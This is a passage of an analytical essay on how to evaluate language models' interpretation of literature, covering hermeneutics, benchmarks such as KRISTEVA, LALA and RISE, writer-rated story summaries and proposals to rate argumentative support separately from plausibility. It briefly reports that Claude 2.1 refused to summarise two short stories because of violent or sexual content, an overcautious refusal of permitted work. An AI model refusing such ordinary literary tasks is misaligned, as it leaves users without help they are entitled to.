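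| Result | 7.4 out of 10 | Both drafts, with each reader's judgment and reasons |

The first draft of the poem ends with the grandfather resting "in the sea's arms". The model judge rates this consoling image highly, but Nora hates it because her grandfather's brother drowned. One model might replace only the last line. A better one would also rewrite the earlier verses, which portray the sea as a friend too. This illustrates the hermeneutic circle, since changing one line alters the sense of the whole poem. The usual test would not distinguish these two models.

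The second draft contains the line "You taught us how to leave." Nora hears praise for a man who encouraged his children to go away and study, while her grandmother hears a complaint about his months at sea. The critic admires the line because both things were true of him. An evaluator who had to assign a single gold label would have to favour one of these responses, but here the evaluator can record all three.

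Nora has a good reason to cut the line if it would hurt the widow at her husband's funeral, even if the critic would rather keep it in a published version. Rewarding every poem for ambiguity would therefore be as bad a mistake as rewarding every poem for clarity.

### Would such tests work?

The new test shows whether one model helped Nora, but it is a poor way to compare models. If another family tries a different model, the results may differ because the families are different. If Nora tries both models herself, she will know better what to ask for when she uses the second one.

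Researchers can reduce these problems by recruiting many families and varying the order of the models, but then they have to add up the results. Suppose 30 families try both models and 18 prefer model A. Even if families in general had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 36% of the time, so the experiment wouldn't show which model is better. It would also reduce the families' reasons to a preference rate of 60%.

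The benchmarks that *Computational Hermeneutics* praises have made the same compromise. MT-Bench-101 tests models in longer conversations. CulturalFrames uses more than 10,000 human annotations to study whether AI-generated images meet cultural expectations. VideoNorms compares Chinese and American social norms, and HELM measures several qualities besides accuracy. Each follows at least one of the principles but still produces scores. This doesn't contradict the paper, which calls for better benchmarks and never rules out numbers, but it makes the paper's examples much closer to ordinary benchmarks than to Nora's test.

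Evaluators could keep more information by reporting several results separately. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) proposes six criteria for "hermeneutic quality". They include whether an interpretation of one part fits the whole, whether the system notices ambiguity, whether it offers more than one reading and whether it supports its claims with evidence. Existing tests already cover some of these. Hershcovich and colleagues similarly want to combine tests of evidence with a record of where scholars disagree.

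*Computational Hermeneutics* makes the more ambitious claim that language models themselves interpret, although not as people do. The paper calls them "context machines" because they predict what comes next from everything in the current context. It also describes self-attention, a central part of most language models, as the hermeneutic circle in action. Self-attention updates the model's representation of each word by mixing in information from other words, giving more weight to some than to others. This repeats through many layers, so the parts and the whole seem to inform each other.

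Language models do resemble Gadamer's reader, but only to a limited extent. In models that write text from left to right, a word can usually take information only from earlier words. When such a model reads Milton's "Fruit" and then "Forbidden Tree", it doesn't go back and change its representation of "Fruit", so any correction has to be made in its representations of later words. Gadamer's reader also tests a guess about the whole text and may abandon it, and the mechanism doesn't guarantee that a model will do this. A model may do something similar when it writes out its reasoning, but researchers would have to show this from its behaviour.

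The paper also connects plurality with the fact that a model gives probabilities to many possible next words. But these words are often just different ways to say the same thing. If a model gives similar probabilities to "bare" and "leafless", for example, those probabilities don't represent two interpretations of a tree. The three principles don't depend on these comparisons, and Nora's objections would matter just as much if the model worked in an entirely different way.

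### Can a measurement tell an error from an invention?

Hua and Raley raise a problem that better test design might not solve. Their example of an invention comes from a GPT-2 sample of 2019, which reported a herd of unicorns in the Andes and gave the animals four horns. Their example of an error is a legal citation to a case that doesn't exist. Both are improbable and both are false, but readers enjoyed the unicorns. The argument can be set out in five steps:

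1. Developers train and compare models by means of single numbers, such as a reward or a benchmark score.
2. These numbers can show how far a text departs from what is usual or preferred.
3. Whether a departure is an error or an invention depends on how people interpret it.
4. No number can settle that interpretation.
5. Evaluators therefore need a theory of judgment, an account of what makes some departures valuable, and measurement can't provide one.

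The clearest case is surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is. If a model gives a word a probability of p, its surprisal is −log₂ p. Suppose the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 to "four" in a sentence about a unicorn's horns, and the same probability to a word in a false citation. Both words have a surprisal of 10 bits, so the measure doesn't distinguish a word that may delight a reader from one that may mislead a court.

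Hua and Raley direct the same argument at researchers who criticise benchmarks from inside computer science. Koch and colleagues showed in 2021 that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of dataset use in the field. This shows who sets the tests, but not which qualities the tests should reward. Saxon and colleagues proposed in 2024 to replace general leaderboards with instruments built for particular purposes, but someone would still have to decide what each one should measure. Hua and Raley think literary studies has worked on this kind of question throughout its history and that nobody has asked its scholars for help.

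These scholars say optimisation works when a program can check the answer, as with a proof or a piece of code. They don't object to writing by strict rules either. Georges Perec wrote a novel, *La Disparition*, without the letter "e", and the rule forced him into unusual language. A program can check that a novel has no "e", but following the rule doesn't make the novel good. Training on annotators' preferences usually leads to more conventional language, because it rewards what most annotators find acceptable.

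Humanities scholars say that schools, academies and editors used to set the standards for language, often harshly, but people could argue with them. They object that nobody can challenge the judgment of a benchmark or of a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. The objection is fair in the case of a writer whose odd sentence gets a low reward, but less fair to benchmarks, since researchers have publicly disputed gold labels, corrected exam answers and abandoned whole tests.

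Hua and Raley also understate what reward models can do. They write that the mathematics of alignment, the effort to make models behave as people want, can't distinguish the false citation from the unicorn. But a reward model scores an answer together with the request, so it can learn the difference from annotators who mark down an invented case in a legal brief and approve of an invented animal in a fantasy story.

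As evidence, Hua and Raley report that when Claude Opus 4.7 received the original unicorn prompt in April 2026, it explained that unicorns are mythological. That reply is duller than GPT-2's, though the prompt reads like the start of a news report and doesn't ask for a story. Hua and Raley acknowledge that current models can be whimsical on request, but they regret the loss of strangeness that nobody requested.

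Writing that changes people's idea of what good writing is is harder for reward models to judge. Hua and Raley argue that a judge trained on past judgments can only rate a new work by old standards. This is plausible, though human critics also learn from past judgments and have often dismissed work that later readers admired. Criticism has the advantage that another critic can defend the rejected work and change people's minds, whereas training may already have discouraged a model from writing anything like it.

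Hua and Raley call for a theory of judgment, and their reading of a GPT-2 sample shows why they need one. Asked to complete a horror story, GPT-2 produced a narrator who does not want to be "stuck in a time loop" and wishes for a goal. Hua and Raley connect this to how the model produces each word from the words before it. A character named Lisbeth then gives orders and says the narrator has been good for her, which reminds them of a reward model. They concede that the sample would not count as good writing under any scoring guide, but they value it because it invites rereading.

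The reading is clever, but like the one Fish's students gave to a list of surnames, it doesn't show that the text deserves the credit. OpenAI released about two million of these samples, so a patient reader was bound to find some that seemed meaningful. Hua and Raley propose "controlled variance" to separate valuable accidents from ordinary ones, which means judging generated language by whether it leaves room for unexpected turns that can still matter. They don't explain how two critics who disagreed about the Lisbeth story could use it to decide between their views.

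### Better benchmarks, or none?

Some humanists want better benchmarks and more of them. RISE's *Two new papers on LLM benchmarking for humanities tasks* describes a journal collection that aims to make benchmarking common practice in the humanities, partly so that scholars can choose the right model for a particular job. Developers already pay attention to benchmarks, so Kommers and colleagues see them as a way for humanities scholars to influence AI.

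Hua and Raley think that rewarding models for ambiguity or strangeness would defeat its own purpose, because the models would learn the recognisable signs of those qualities. "A benchmark for estrangement is not estrangement," they write. Estrangement is the critics' term for making familiar things seem strange. They cite a 2026 competition that offered $10,000 for the best fiction written entirely by AI. Entrants tried to avoid the usual faults of machine prose, and by their own accounts their stories converged on the clean, restrained style of a writing workshop. One contest is weak evidence, partly because entrants often used similar methods, but the result is what we would expect if Hua and Raley are right.

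Humanities scholars also disagree about the models themselves. In *Mapping the latent spaces of culture* (2021), Underwood disputes the claim that language models have no access to meaning. He points out that historians regularly find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes and other patterns that no single author planned. He wants researchers to train models on different periods and groups and compare the models' perspectives, so for him a model's bias can be something to study. Martin recalls a discussion in which he was excited about interpreting what models produce, while Lauren Klein was far more cautious. He jokes that if AI were a train, Klein would want to blow up the tracks and reconsider train travel. He was troubled that the humanities had no common response.

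Some of the later papers may agree less than their shared authors suggest. Martin and Maria Antoniak co-wrote both *Provocations from the Humanities*, which says that people make meaning and models only make words, and *Computational Hermeneutics*, which says that models do a kind of interpretation. Both claims can be true if a model's kind of interpretation differs enough from a person's, but neither paper says exactly how the two differ.

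The dispute over benchmarks is partly about how the results are used. A record of how Nora's family responded to a poem does no harm to poetry. If a developer collected thousands of such records and trained a model to please similar families, the model might well learn a standard way to write about dead fishermen. Hua and Raley's objection is much stronger against training models on a score than against reporting one. Developers tend to train for widely watched tests, so evaluators who wanted to report scores without having models trained on them would need to keep their requests private and change them regularly.

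Humanistic evaluations would also need people to do the work, whereas an ordinary benchmark can score thousands of elegies without paid critics to read them. Klein and colleagues want humanities scholars to join AI projects from the beginning, with coauthor credit and proper funding, because they usually teach more and earn less than technical researchers.

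## Can the interpretation of literature be tested with right and wrong answers?

Humanistic evaluation needs people who can judge an interpretation, and universities already employ thousands of them. College English teachers grade tens of millions of essays each year, and many of those essays argue for a reading of a text. In *KRISTEVA*, Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) turned a few dozen graded essays into a multiple-choice test, which they describe as the first benchmark for close reading. A program can score the test at almost no cost, so it would be very useful if its scores distinguished good readers from bad ones.

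### How 49 essays became 1,331 questions

The essays come from three exams in an introductory world literature course taken mostly by first-year students. In each exam, students analysed a short passage from a work they had studied. They followed a teaching method from the University of Texas at Austin that divides close reading into steps. KRISTEVA uses three of these steps: finding stylistic devices such as metaphor or alliteration, naming relevant contexts outside the text such as the history of the period, and explaining how a device and a context are connected.

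Sui and colleagues started with 49 essays and dropped any with a grade below 80%. The model GPT-4o then extracted the students' points, which became the correct answers. Its instructions include an example about word choice, in which a student says that "gnawing", "rage" and "crying" give a passage an eerie, dark tone. That point could become a question as follows:

1. GPT-4o records the type of device, the words that make it up and the purpose the student gave for it.
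2. A template turns the record into a question, which here asks for the purpose of the word choice.
3. Another model, o1-preview, writes three wrong options that resemble the student's answer in structure but offer a less convincing interpretation.
4. A program shuffles the four options.

The finished question might look like this. Only option B comes from the example, and the others are invented.

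- A. To create a solemn tone that suits a public ceremony
- B. To create an eerie and dark tone that fits the whole passage
- C. To create a playful tone that makes fun of the speaker
- D. To present grief as an animal that is eating the speaker alive

KRISTEVA would count B as correct and give a model no credit for choosing D. But gnawing is something animals do, so if the passage were about grief, D would explain the words better than B, which could describe almost any gloomy poem.

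To reduce this risk, the course instructor checked that every correct answer left room for three worse ones. o1-preview wrote the wrong options for 1,178 of the questions, and the rest use other points from the student's essay. The instructor's check doesn't guarantee that the options o1-preview wrote were worse than the correct answer. Sui and colleagues inspected options from several models and chose o1-preview because its options were the most relevant and challenging, but the most challenging wrong option is often nearly right.

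### Did people do better than the models?

Sui and colleagues tested 19 models, all released by the end of 2024. Three doctoral students in the humanities, here called the readers, answered a sample of the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on each of the 11 tasks. "Best model" and "best reader" mean the model and the reader that scored highest on that task.

| What the question asks | Questions | Guessing | Best model | Best reader | Readers' average |
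|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which device a line contains | 209 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 66.7 | 57.1 |
| Where a device occurs | 144 | 24.7 | 98.6 | 100 | 97.5 |
| What the device consists of | 209 | 25.6 | 83.3 | 91.7 | 67.3 |
| What the device is for | 166 | 22.2 | 67.5 | 71.4 | 60.7 |
| Which device matters most | 53 | 37.7 | 62.3 | 75.0 | 28.8 |
| Why that device matters | 160 | 24.1 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 58.5 |
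| Which context is relevant | 139 | 25.0 | 67.6 | 75.0 | 69.3 |
| Which context matters most | 42 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 25.1 |
| Why that context matters | 76 | 28.2 | 78.9 | 100 | 78.9 |
| Which device a context helps explain | 66 | 24.5 | 47.0 | 71.4 | 52.8 |
| How the device and context are connected | 67 | 23.1 | 91.0 | 100 | 78.2 |

The best reader beat the best model on ten of the eleven tasks, and Sui and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind people. But the best reader differs from task to task, and luck affected the readers' scores far more than the models', because the models answered every question while each reader took only one or two short tests, each based on three essays. For example, the benchmark has only about one question per essay asking which context matters most, so a reader who took one test answered about three of them. One reader scored 66.7% on this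 task and another scored zero.

Overall, however, the models scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, while guessing would have yielded 25.5%. The readers averaged 65.6%, and seven of the models scored higher. The top model was Phi-4, a fairly small one from Microsoft. The best reader scored 74.7%, but answered roughly 80 or 160 questions, so the margin of error is about seven to ten points either way.

The readers also disagreed. Sui and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is read on the same scale as Cohen's kappa. Alpha was 0.644 for two readers from a Classics department and 0.523 for one reader from Classics and one from English. Whenever two trained readers chose different options, the answer key marked at least one of them wrong, whereas a soft label could have recorded the disagreement.

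These results don't establish that the models trailed people, even in 2025. Sui and colleagues think the readers scored below their ability, because two had trouble adjusting to the format and the third felt short of time. That is plausible, but it also suggests that the score partly measures skill at multiple-choice tests.

There seem to be no published KRISTEVA scores for newer models, but one newer model has beaten human experts on another test, which asks for the quotation missing from a piece of literary analysis. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports 62.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50% for human experts on 292 examples. The answer key records a fact, the words the critic quoted, although a different quotation might sometimes have supported the argument just as well.

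### What makes an answer correct?

Sui and colleagues agree with most critics that no interpretation of a literary work is objectively correct. But they say some interpretations are more reasonable than others, and some are clearly wrong. That is enough for a multiple-choice question, because one option can be the best of four without being the only good reading of the passage.

This defence is fair when the options are very different. A question about Sonnet 73 could offer monasteries, churches bombed in 1940 and bankrupt singers as explanations of the "ruin'd choirs", and hardly any critic would object to monasteries as the answer. But if the question were whether "that" in the last line means the speaker or the listener's youth, any answer key would mark some good readers wrong. The format can test whether people reject bad readings, but not whether they would have found a good one themselves,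 because the question supplies it.

Using graded essays doesn't solve this problem. The course's marking scheme gave points for each "plausible claim" about why a device or context mattered, so a student could earn a high grade by making several. KRISTEVA treats each such claim as the correct answer to a question.

The questions about importance show the weakness most clearly. GPT-4o's instructions provide no place to record whether a student ranked one context above another, so the "most significant" context is apparently the one whose significance the student discussed. On these questions the best model scored 35.7%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the readers averaged less than that. The sample of readers is very small, but the models answered all 42 questions. The most likely explanation is that the passage doesn't determine which context matters most.

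The wrong options may also affect the scores. In three tasks, they are other points from the same essay, and the best model scored 62.3%, 35.7% and 47.0%. It scored at least 67.5% on seven of the other eight tasks. Two of the three harder tasks ask about importance, which could explain much of the difference, but as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, options written by a model may also be easier for a model to eliminate. Researchers could test this by hiding the passage, as others did with the premise in inference datasets, and measuring how often models still pick the student's answer.

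The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) notes that most literary benchmarks have only multiple-choice or two-option questions. Sui and colleagues chose multiple choice because it is the usual format in NLP, and they plan a version in which models write their own close readings. Hershcovich and colleagues also propose open-ended assignments as the next step after KRISTEVA.

An open-ended question can have an answer key. For *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) collected 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, who each wrote ideal answers to their own questions. Human assessors compared the models' answers with the ideal ones and gave 0, 1 or 2 points. In one question, someone replies to a friend who wants to tell a long story, "Drop the lore man." To get full marks, a model has to explain that this could mean either "tell me the backstory"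 or "leave it out". An answer key can therefore require a model to recognise ambiguity, provided the person who wrote the key noticed it.

Another LALA question quotes Othello calling Desdemona an "excellent wretch" and asks how the speech demonstrates his jealous suspicions. According to the ideal answer, he has no suspicions yet, and "wretch" was a term of great tenderness. A model that accepts the question's premise gets the order of events wrong, so it is reasonable to mark it down. But the ideal answer also calls his affection "unambiguous", although in the same speech he imagines no longer loving her. A critic who interpreted that as a warning could lose a point for saying so. Foster and colleagues tested 17 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that even the strongest struggled with ambiguity and literary style.

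### The case for ground truth in the humanities

Machine-learning researchers use "ground truth" for the reference answers against which they check a system. *Ground Truths in the Humanities* (Oortwijn, van den Berg and Betti, 2020), a one-page workshop statement, argues that the humanities can and should have ground truths, although some humanists think this is impossible because their subjects deal in interpretation and argument. General benchmarks don't show whether a program works on specialised texts, so someone with expert knowledge has to check it. According to the paper, experts can construct a ground truth wherever such knowledge exists.

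They also answer the objection that concepts in the humanities have several valid definitions. They reply that scientists have to interpret their concepts too, and that an interpretation in the humanities still has to fit the text and explain it better than competing interpretations do.

In their method, researchers define a concept before anyone labels a text. Suppose historians of philosophy want a program to find passages that treat science as a body of truths derived from first principles. They would first write down the concept's parts and how those parts are related, for example that every science has principles from which its other truths follow. They would then use this scheme to label a sample of passages and compare the program's results with their labels. Other historians could see exactly what the labels mean, or write a rival scheme and label the same passages differently.

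Oortwijn and colleagues' method suits research on concepts, because historians have to say which concept they are looking for anyway. It suits poetry less well, because a critic who settled on one best-supported meaning for the "ruin'd choirs" before reading the sonnet would lose the effect that Empson wanted to explain. Oortwijn and colleagues offer the method only for work on concepts and say that other fields should develop their own.

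RISE, a research support unit at the University of Basel with its own benchmarks, describes ground truth in the humanities as a set of explicit interpretive choices by scholars, not as objective correctness. *From Experiments to Epistemic Practice* (Hindermann, Kasper et al., 2026) proposes publishing the data, procedures and metrics so that the reasons for choosing a model become "explicit and contestable". *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff) argues that people construct reference answers in every field that uses machine learning, usually without reporting the choices they made.

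### Why transcription is easier to score

According to RISE's *About* (2026), the suite had 13 benchmarks by November 2026. They mostly test practical work on historical documents, such as transcribing a page or extracting names and dates.

RISE's *Medieval Manuscripts* uses 12 pages from a fifteenth-century account of two pilgrimages to Jerusalem. Ina Serif, an expert on such texts, transcribed the pages under fixed rules, such as keeping the original spelling and leaving abbreviations as they are. The main score is the character error rate, the number of single-character changes needed to correct a model's transcription, divided by the length of the reference text.

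For example, the reference has "Vnd ein pferit die mir vnd", which is 26 characters long. A model that writes "und" for the first word makes one error, for an error rate of 1 ÷ 26, or 0.038. The error is only in spelling, since "vnd" is an old form of "und", the German for "and". An editor preparing a modernised edition would want "und", but Serif's rules, which are stated in the prompt, require "vnd".

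RISE therefore says that the score measures agreement with the annotator's conventions. The scoring also involves choices, such as counting the folio number, which is one or two characters long, as much as a main text of several hundred. On 20 November 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, had an error rate of 0.088, and the median was 0.296.

Even a simple task can partly measure something other than what it seems to test. In another RISE benchmark, models draw a box around each entry in an 1890 Basel business directory. RISE's *News* explains that the prompt asks for coordinates in pixels, but about 30 models answered on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Gemini 4 Argon scored about 1 out of 100 but would have scored about 95 if the program had read its numbers on that scale. The scholars also had to decide what counted as an entry, and they left out the headings for each trade.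 Kwok (2026) observes in *Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities* that benchmarking in the digital humanities increasingly begins with such decisions.

These choices do little harm because a rule can settle them in advance. "Keep the original spelling" applies to every word, and a historian who dislikes it can write a different rule and score the models again. Finding where a device occurs in a poem is nearly as simple, and the best models tested on KRISTEVA got almost all of those questions right. Nobody could write a comparable rule for which context matters most in a poem, since that depends on the argument a critic wants to make. A teacher could still publish a preferred answer and say openly that it is a choice, but the score would then measure how often a model agrees with that teacher.

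### Writers as judges of their own stories

The obvious source of ground truth for a new story is its author. For *Reading Subtext*, a Columbia University study, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine writers, eight with writing degrees. The writers contributed 25 short stories that had never appeared online, so models couldn't repeat other people's commentary on them. In December 2023 and January 2024, three models summarised the stories, and each writer rated the summaries of their own work from 1 to 4 on four qualities, including faithfulness (whether the summary got the details right) and analysis of the story's themes.

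| Model | Average for faithfulness | Top mark for faithfulness | Average for analysis | Top mark for analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.12 | 44% | 3.40 | 56% |
| Claude 2.1 | 2.65 | 30% | 3.26 | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.92 | 8% | 2.76 | 20% |

Claude refused to summarise two of the stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery, so its figures cover the other 23.

Some summaries were clearly wrong about things the story never states. In one story, a narrator on a mountain says, "The cold settled into me," which the writer meant as a death. A summary said that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit. In another, an unreliable narrator claims to want a "small, normal life" and says a woman he has met is just like him, adding that she loves travelling. GPT-4 reported that they both wanted a simple life. All three models got slightly lower average ratings on the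 ten stories with unreliable narrators than on the other fifteen.

The ratings for analysis depend more on the writer's authority. A summary earned the top mark if it touched on themes or feelings the writer had hoped to communicate, so the rating rewarded agreement with the writer's intention, much as Hirsch would have wanted. Yet one writer praised a summary for analysis "that even I—the writer—hadn't done!" Hirsch would not have counted that analysis as part of the story's meaning, but the writer welcomed it. Only one person judged each story, so the study can't show whether other good readers would have agreed.

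Readers' knowledge of an author can affect how they interpret a text. In *Beneath the Surface* (2026), the author's name significantly changed how models interpreted allegories, so a test of interpretation should specify whether the model knows who wrote the text.

Subbiah and colleagues also tried replacing the writers with model judges, using the same four questions. GPT-4's ratings correlated only weakly with the writers' on most qualities, and Claude's did not correlate significantly on any. Claude gave 85% of the summaries full marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave full marks to 27%.

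*Can AI Understand Literature?* (Young, 2026), an article for Columbia's engineering school, presents the study as evidence about current models. It quotes Subbiah as saying that even the best model is "essentially a coin flip" for reliable analysis, while a trained human analyst would be consistently strong. "Coin flip" fairly describes GPT-4 in late 2023, whose summaries earned top marks 54% of the time on average across the four qualities, but the result is weak evidence about models released three years later. The study also had no summaries by human analysts, so it didn't test how consistent they would be.

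## How can an interpretation be judged when several readings are defensible?

Brooks found horror in Wordsworth's poem about a dead girl, and Bateson found consolation. Each could have rejected the other's conclusion and still admitted that it was well argued from the text. Teachers make the same distinction when they give a high mark to an essay they disagree with. In an article of September 2026, Hershcovich and colleagues propose evaluating language models this way, with literary scholars judging how well a model supports its interpretation separately from whether they share it.

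If scholars can do this reliably, evaluators could call one answer better than another without a gold label for what the text means. So far this is only a proposal. The article has no new data, and Hershcovich and colleagues say the reliability of such judgments still needs testing.

### Three judgments of one answer

Under the proposal, a scholar who reads a model's answer considers three questions:

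1. Does it contain identifiable errors, such as invented evidence or a statement credited to the wrong person?
2. How well does it connect accurate evidence and relevant context to its interpretation, and how does it treat the alternatives?
3. How plausible is the interpretation? This is a matter of degree, and several interpretations can be plausible at once.

Hershcovich and colleagues illustrate this with "The Supper at Elsinore", a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen. The elderly Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a difficult winter journey, and the narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem". In the Book of Revelation, this is the heavenly city, built of gold and precious stones, but Blixen's narrator then describes ordinary streets. A model has to explain what the allusion adds to the portrait of Madam Bæk.

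The image of heaven can be read as connected with her failing health and approaching death. It can also be read as gentle comedy, in which she inspects heaven with the same practical judgment she brings to Copenhagen. Either reading has to account for the fact that she accepts the city and that the narrator makes the comparison. An answer that said Blixen's streets were gold would fail on the first question, even if the rest was elegant.

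In the invented ratings below, three scholars read two answers, one defending each interpretation. They found no errors in either, and rated support and plausibility from 1 to 5.

| | Scholar A | Scholar B | Scholar C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality: support | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Comedy: support | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.67 |
| Mortality: plausibility | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.67 |
| Comedy: plausibility | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3.67 |

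Only Scholar C finds both readings fairly plausible. A strongly prefers mortality and B strongly prefers comedy. The averages don't show this disagreement, since three scholars who each gave both readings a 3 or a 4 could have produced the same 3.67. Hershcovich and colleagues would therefore keep every scholar's ratings and explanations, as researchers who study human label variation keep individual labels. Unlike a split vote, the ratings also show that A thinks the answer is a good defence of a reading that is probably wrong, because A gives the comic reading only 2 for plausibility but 4 for support.

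Madam Bæk's arrival can be both ominous and funny, so each reading gets its own rating. Other readings exclude each other. The governess in *The Turn of the Screw* either sees real ghosts or imagines them, so a scholar could divide 100% between the two. Two scholars who both answer 50–50 are unsure, while two who answer 90–10 and 10–90 disagree. The proposal distinguishes these cases, although the average is 50–50 in both.

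### Claim, evidence and warrant

The scholars also need a record of what they are judging. It would contain the question, the materials the model had, the proposed reading, the passages it cites, its assumptions about context, how these connect, and what might change the reading. It would also state whether a claim is about one passage, a genre or a whole period. Hershcovich and colleagues don't want a rigid form, because models could earn credit for filling it in at length.

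At the centre of this record is a structure that they take from *The Uses of Argument* (1958), by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. An argument makes a claim and offers evidence for it. It also relies on a warrant, which is the reason why the evidence supports the claim. People often leave the warrant unstated. The two readings of Blixen could be written out like this:

| | Mortality | Comedy |
|---|---|---|
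| Claim | The allusion suggests that Madam Bæk is near death | The allusion makes gentle fun of her |
| Evidence | A frail old woman arrives in a city that the narrator compares to heaven | The city has ordinary streets, and she looks at it with a practical eye |
| Warrant | Christians traditionally hope to enter the heavenly city after they die | Comparing an everyday thing to something grand often makes it comic |

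Both readings depend on the same comparison, so A and B can't settle their dispute by quoting it again. Each can accept that the other's warrant is sound in general. They disagree about how much weight it deserves in this story, which is a question of plausibility. By contrast, if a model claimed that the story was about the Crusades because it mentions Jerusalem, the answer would be weak because it would have accurate evidence but no good warrant.

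A good warrant does not show how the model reached its answer. Hershcovich and colleagues note that a model's explanation can differ from the computation that produced the reading. Their protocol evaluates the written argument, as a teacher does with an essay.

### Changing a reading for the right reasons

The proposal also tests how a model responds to a scholar's criticism of its answer. Suppose a model has defended the mortality reading without mentioning the missing gold, and a scholar points this out. This is a reason to revise the answer, and a good revision would explain how the ordinary streets fit the reading or make the claim more modest.

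Now suppose the scholar says only that the passage is obviously a joke. The scholar is asking for agreement without giving a reason, so a model with a well-supported reading should keep it and explain why. Hershcovich and colleagues worry that training on scholars' feedback could make models so compliant that they give up a sound interpretation whenever anyone challenges it. The test needs both good and bad objections, because a model that always conceded would do well if every objection were good.

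The Copenhagen group would also vary whether a model reads only the passage, the whole story, or the story with scholarly commentary. A later scene may undermine a reading that seemed reasonable at first. Commentary may improve the analysis, or it may only "make a weak claim look documented". The group has yet to report any of these planned experiments.

### A register of ambiguities

In *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, also from September 2026, Harvard computer scientist Behrooz Razeghi starts from the related worry that people in courts and classrooms may treat a model's fluent reading of a text as its settled meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of Judge Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". A judge would normally compare competing definitions and justify a choice between them, but a single confident answer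 could hide the alternatives and replace the justification.

Razeghi's six dimensions of hermeneutic quality apply to the whole exchange between a person and a model. They partly overlap with the Copenhagen proposal.

| Razeghi's dimension | What an evaluator checks | Closest part of the Copenhagen proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Part–whole integrity | Whether each claim fits its source and the claims fit the text as a whole | Errors and support |
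| Ambiguity sensitivity | Whether the answer identifies what the evidence leaves open | Treatment of alternatives |
| Plurality | Whether it offers readings that really differ | Separate plausibility ratings |
| Evidence discipline and traceability | Whether a reader can trace every claim to an exact passage | The record of cited passages |
| Procedural reflexivity | Whether a draft, a critique and a revision show specific faults being repaired | Revision after criticism |
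| User appropriation | Whether people can challenge the answer, edit it and use it in their own reasoning | None |

Razeghi wants the model to produce an "ambiguity register", a list of the points that the evidence doesn't settle. Each entry quotes the unclear words or names the doubtful inference, and gives at least two readings. If the user could settle the point, the model asks. Otherwise it marks every later claim that depends on which reading is chosen. An entry for the Blixen passage might quote "new Jerusalem" and give the two readings. If the model then said that the narrator is preparing us for Madam Bæk's death, it would have to mark this as true only on the first reading. The three Copenhagen ratings could miss this dependence because they apply to an answer as a whole.

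The register works best when one more fact, such as which country's law applies, would settle the question. Razeghi calls ambiguity a resource, but he wants the model to express more confidence only as the register gets shorter. There may be no reason to remove the entry in Blixen's story, since a reader can be confident that both meanings are present.

He also wants models to separate claims that their sources support from claims that go further, which he calls extrapolations. A claim counts as supported only if it follows from the cited passage and the assumptions declared at the start. The passage about Copenhagen doesn't imply that Madam Bæk will soon die, or that she is funny. Unless a critic declared the warrants in advance, both readings would be extrapolations, and so would most good literary criticism. The label would be accurate, but an evaluator would still have to tell good extrapolations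 from bad ones, as the Copenhagen scholars would when they rate support.

Razeghi's contribution is conceptual too. He cites existing tests that could measure parts of his scheme, but he has not tried out the six dimensions or the register on real users.

### Do experts agree more about support than about conclusions?

The Copenhagen proposal is useful only if scholars agree more about whether a reading is supported than about what the text means. Otherwise, a judgment about support would be just another opinion. There seem to be no published tests of this with literary scholars, and research on other subjects gives mixed results.

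In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed research papers on whether microbes cause cancer. Their ratings of the strength of a paper's evidence were among those they agreed on most, while they agreed least on a cumulative score for the whole case. This is encouraging because the proposal depends on such a pattern, but judging laboratory and clinical research by set criteria is very different from judging an essay on Blixen.

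In a study of law exams, examiners agreed on the conclusions of the disputed answers and disagreed only about whether the reasoning was good enough. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners mark the same 15 essay answers. The official marking rules consider both the final answer and the quality of the reasoning. The examiners gave similar marks on ten essays. The other five answered a question about the limits of a company director's authority. In the disputed cases, the candidate reached the correct conclusion without naming the section of the law that decided the matter. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2.

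*Decide less, communicate more* (2025) also gives reason for doubt. Five medical experts had to connect the same research abstracts to medical claims. Their agreement remained low on every label, even after several rounds of improving the task.

A more precise definition of support doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020) had people rate thousands of arguments from online forums on several qualities. One was cogency, which means that an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. This is close to what the Copenhagen scholars would rate. The study used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the average ratings of trained linguists and those of online workers. The two groups agreed less on cogency than on overall quality. For answers on a question-and-answer site, alpha was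 0.42 for cogency and 0.53 for overall quality. For debate posts, it was 0.14 and 0.19.

One of these arguments claimed to defend censorship. The writer said that if everyone repeated what "Our Leader" believes, there would be no need for firing squads. Two linguists gave it 4 out of 5 for cogency and the third gave it 2. Their ratings for effectiveness were 1, 5 and 2. The text may be ironic, and a reader who takes it literally is judging a different argument from a reader who sees irony. This ambiguity should be less of a problem with models' answers, where arguments are normally in plain prose.

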